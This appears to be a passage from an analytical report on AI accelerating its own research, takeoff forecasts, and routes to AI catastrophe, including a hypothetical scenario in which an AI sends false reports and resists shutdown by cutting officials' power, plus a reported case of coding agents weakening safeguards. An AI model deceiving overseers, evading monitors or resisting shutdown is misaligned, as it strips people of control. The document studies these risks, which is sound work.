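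That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so the result may not hold for messier work. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. But nobody ran a controlled experiment, and because of Anthropic's redactions, readers largely have to trust METR's judgement that AI is the main cause.

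The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the overall pace requires a much larger increase in the pace of researchers' work.

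1. AI improves through larger training runs and through better methods. Suppose training runs used to provide 40% of the progress and methods 60%. If the training runs keep growing at their old rate, doubling the total means raising the contribution from methods from 60 to 160, or about 2.7 times. Cotra allows for anything from 2 to 3 times.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to √(work × computing power). Tripling the pace without more computing power therefore takes nine times as much work, and doubling it takes four times as much.
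3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more work, perhaps ten times the old amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. The calculation is very sensitive to METR's estimate. With the same 40–60 split, an overall speed-up of 1.1 would require only 1.4 times as much work in the second step, while one of 2.9 would require about 17 times as much.

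Cotra calculates that if better AI keeps speeding up research, which in turn produces better AI, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. The best score on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks rose in a straight line after September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Mowshowitz points out that the case for acceleration is much clearer with Anthropic's unreleased models included. A fast takeoff could therefore be well under way inside a company before anyone outside had good evidence of it.

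The companies' own warnings have moved in the same direction. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

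OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. But as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) points out, researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the figures don't isolate improvements in ability. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

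OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a small piece of evidence, but coming up with ideas is the part of research that people might have expected to keep longest.

By contrast, Google found no significant speed-up in its AI research as a whole, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October. AI had taken over some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Yet in late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

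Both statements could be true. Kavukcuoglu seems to have meant that AI helps people design, train and debug its successors. That help could contribute a lot to progress without making it faster if the research was also getting harder. Google's situation could also have changed in the few weeks between the statements. The October finding is better evidence about speed than the later interview remark because it came from an assessment of that question.

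#### Two forecasts

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel moved his AI forecast much earlier. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers in about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

Two weeks later, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that rapidly accelerating progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

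Kapoor and colleagues found a gap between easily checked tasks and open-ended research. This is a good reason to doubt that other fields will follow mathematics as quickly as Patel expects, because a computer can check a proof much more easily than it can check whether a research direction is worth a year's work.

If Patel's dates are right, the slow routes would have only a few years to unfold before AI might be capable of a traditional takeover. AI could spend more than a decade replacing workers, soldiers and officials first if Erdil's median date is right. But even someone who accepts Erdil's figures has reason to prepare for a fast takeoff, because a 20% chance is high for something so dangerous.

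### Whether one developer pulls ahead

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's index, with Google's best model slightly behind. In cybersecurity, the best freely downloadable model scored about the same as the leading closed models had six or seven months earlier.

A race this close makes a traditional takeover harder, because other developers' AI might be able to resist. It also makes it harder for a small group to seize control of the whole world. But it makes routes driven by competition more likely, including Critch's production web and gradual disempowerment.

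The same lead in months matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose two companies follow the same path six months apart. If the leader's research speeds up tenfold, it makes what would have been five years of progress before its rival reaches the point where the speedup began. A company could therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage without increasing its lead in months.

Public scores can't show how close the companies are in capability, because each may have stronger models it hasn't released. Stealing a model could close a gap quickly, which would make a takeover by one system less likely but leave more groups with dangerous AI.

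### Whether alignment works

If alignment fails, the most likely catastrophe is a takeover. It would be by one AI if a developer is far ahead, and perhaps by many if several companies make the same mistake. If alignment succeeds, AI does what its owners want, and the main danger comes from the owners. Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument think that obedient AI would also remove most of that risk. If alignment mostly works but AI still makes inconsistent mistakes on long tasks, as in the hot mess experiments, accidents become a larger share of the danger.

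A route can become a larger share of the risk without becoming much more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an AI takeover is 10% and the chance of a permanent dictatorship is 3%. Better alignment cuts the chance of takeover to 1%, but it also makes AI more useful to dictators, which raises the chance of dictatorship to 5%. Dictatorship then goes from about a quarter of the risk to five-sixths, although the total risk falls from 13% to 6%. Alignment may therefore make dictatorship the main danger, but that isn't an argument against alignment, since the total risk can still fall.

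The recent evidence is mixed. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour. It also reports that the company's estimated work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because of the Hugging Face attack. That increase in effort doesn't guarantee that the methods work.

Faster AI development makes alignment harder. Suppose a company needs four months to test a new model thoroughly. If it builds a new model every year, the testers finish with eight months to spare. If AI helps it build one every three months, the next model arrives before they finish testing the last one. If the untested model also helps build its successor, a flaw could spread to the new model before anyone finds it.

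Anthropic accepts in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

### How much authority people hand over first

An AI that tries to seize an army's computers has to break in and keep the army's engineers out. If the army already lets the AI run those computers, the AI only has to stop obeying. Handing authority to AI therefore reduces the capability it needs for a takeover, and could make one possible even in a slow takeoff. Gradual disempowerment also happens through such handovers, even if the AI never disobeys.

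AI companies are giving AI systems more authority over AI research, the work that matters most for how fast AI advances. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The figure is approximate, partly because Claude helped rate the tasks.

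In one example, Claude found a fault in a data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer's power to refuse protects the company only while the engineer can tell a good repair from a bad one and has time to check. An engineer who approves 200 repairs a day has much less control than one who approves five, even if both have to approve every repair.

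If people keep AI out of critical systems until they have good evidence that it is safe, both gradual disempowerment and an early takeover become less likely. This precaution could still fail in a fast takeoff, because a superintelligent AI might be able to take control of those systems without permission.

### When one route leads into another

These conditions can change during a crisis, and one route can then lead into another. An accident is especially likely to change who holds power because it frightens people. Hitler's government suspended civil liberties the day after an arsonist set fire to the German parliament building in February 1933. A leader who wanted more power could use an AI disaster in the same way, and might sincerely believe that one person needs to be in charge to prevent an AI takeover.

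Here is one way the routes could combine:

1. A country lets AI run its electricity grid and its army's supplies, and dismisses most of the people who used to do it.
2. The AI loses track of a long maintenance job. The resulting blackout kills thousands of people.
3. The president warns that a worse failure could lead to an AI takeover, merges the country's AI companies into one secret project and postpones the election.
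4. Only a dozen officials may inspect the project's work. They miss a flaw in its training, and it produces a highly capable AI that cares more about its scores than about their orders. The president puts it in charge of the grid and the army.
5. The officials discover that the AI has been sending them false reports and try to switch it off. It cuts their power and communications and stays in charge.

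The story starts with gradual disempowerment, moves through an accident and a human power grab, and ends in a takeover. Asking who could still have reversed the situation after each step helps identify where people lost control.

| After step | Who could reverse it | What they would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voters, the government or the companies | Pay to train people to run the services again |
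| 2 | The same people, now with a strong reason to act | The same |
| 3 | The president, or officials and soldiers willing to disobey | Restore elections and outside inspection |
| 4 | Perhaps nobody, though nobody knows it yet | Remove the AI before it can resist |
| 5 | Nobody | – |

The public lost control at step 3, when it could no longer vote the president out, and the president lost control at step 4, while appearing more powerful than ever. Everyone found out at step 5, the only step that fits the definition of a takeover beyond doubt. But if the AI could already have won after step 4, the officials' attempt to stop it came too late.

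Intervening would have been easiest at step 1. If enough people could still have run the grid and the army's supplies by hand, the AI's refusal might have been a serious emergency instead of a permanent defeat. Step 3 was the last point at which people outside the government could plausibly have changed the outcome.

The president's fear of a takeover might have been justified. A single project could end a dangerous race between companies and might use the time gained to build safer AI. But secrecy removed the people most likely to notice the flaw. Pachocki's call for mandatory rules shows that a government can restrain AI companies without putting one person in charge of them all. Those rules would need courts and inspectors who could refuse the president too.

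### How the *International AI Safety Report* treats loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) contains the most official attempt to classify such events. More than 100 experts contributed. The UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 countries each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

The 2025 edition's distinction between active and passive loss of control fits the two ends of the story. Step 5 is active, because the AI works to prevent people from regaining control. Step 1 could be passive, because people hand over important work to a system they may no longer oversee properly. The 2026 edition refers to control that is extremely costly or impossible to regain, which could apply to either form. By that standard, step 1 would count as loss of control only once it had become extremely costly to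 train people to run the services again.

The 2026 edition also classes AI's effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy as *systemic* risks, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, so material relevant to gradual disempowerment may appear there as well as under loss of control. Heise reports early signs that total employment may not fall, though demand for beginners in creative work is already declining. That decline would be a limited loss of bargaining power, far short of disempowerment.

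### What experts expect

Experts disagree about how large the risk is and what form it would take, and their answers depend a great deal on who they are and on the wording of the question.

In a 2021 survey, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance what form an AI catastrophe would take. Of the 135 they contacted, 75 replied. On average, respondents gave only a 16% probability to a single superintelligence and spread the rest over other routes.

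An average can hide disagreement. The average for a superintelligence would be about 16% if every respondent gave it 16%, or if one in six was certain of it and the rest ruled it out. Respondents also had to divide 100% between the scenarios, which is difficult for anyone who expects them to combine. In the story above, better decisions at step 1, 3 or 4 might each have prevented the catastrophe, so there is no obvious way to divide responsibility between them.

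Larger surveys are mostly about how big the risk is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked people who had published AI research about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each participant saw one of three versions of the question. The median answer was 5% for the version about future AI advances in general, 5% for the version that added a limit of 100 years, and 10% for the version about people being unable to control future AI.

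Those answers can't all be right, because a catastrophe caused by uncontrollable AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI and so can't be more probable than the whole category. Different people answered each version, so no participant was inconsistent. But naming a way for the catastrophe to happen probably made it easier to imagine, and a survey that describes a takeover more vividly than a slow decline could make takeover look likelier for the same reason.

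Survey results also depend on which experts are asked. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)* found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least about these ideas were the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read them. A survey of safety researchers will therefore tend to overrepresent concern, while a survey of AI researchers generally will include many people who have never considered the routes in detail.

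Among newer surveys, the one by Saeri and colleagues covers the most kinds of harm. But it can't show which route experts consider most likely, because they rated each harm separately and the survey's threshold for a catastrophe was far below an existential one.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models instead of people for the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe. The answer was "rogue AI" in 88% of responses, an "AI race" in 10%, and accidents caused by careless organisations in 1%. It was almost never deliberate misuse.

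This near-agreement is weak evidence about the world. The middle 90% of the models' risk estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the same range for human researchers who answered the same question was 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating a kind of average of what people have written, shaped by their training. 18% of their explanations referred to experts, surveys or forecasts. If most writing about AI catastrophe describes a takeover, the models would tend to name a takeover whether or not it was the most likely route.

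Kauk's list of causes also made that answer more likely. "Rogue AI" covered flawed objectives, changing goals, power-seeking and deception. Gradual disempowerment had no category, and the closest match was a few examples under "AI race", such as companies automating work until people depend on AI. Each model had to choose exactly one cause and could not choose "other", which the researchers in 2021 had given a quarter of their probability.
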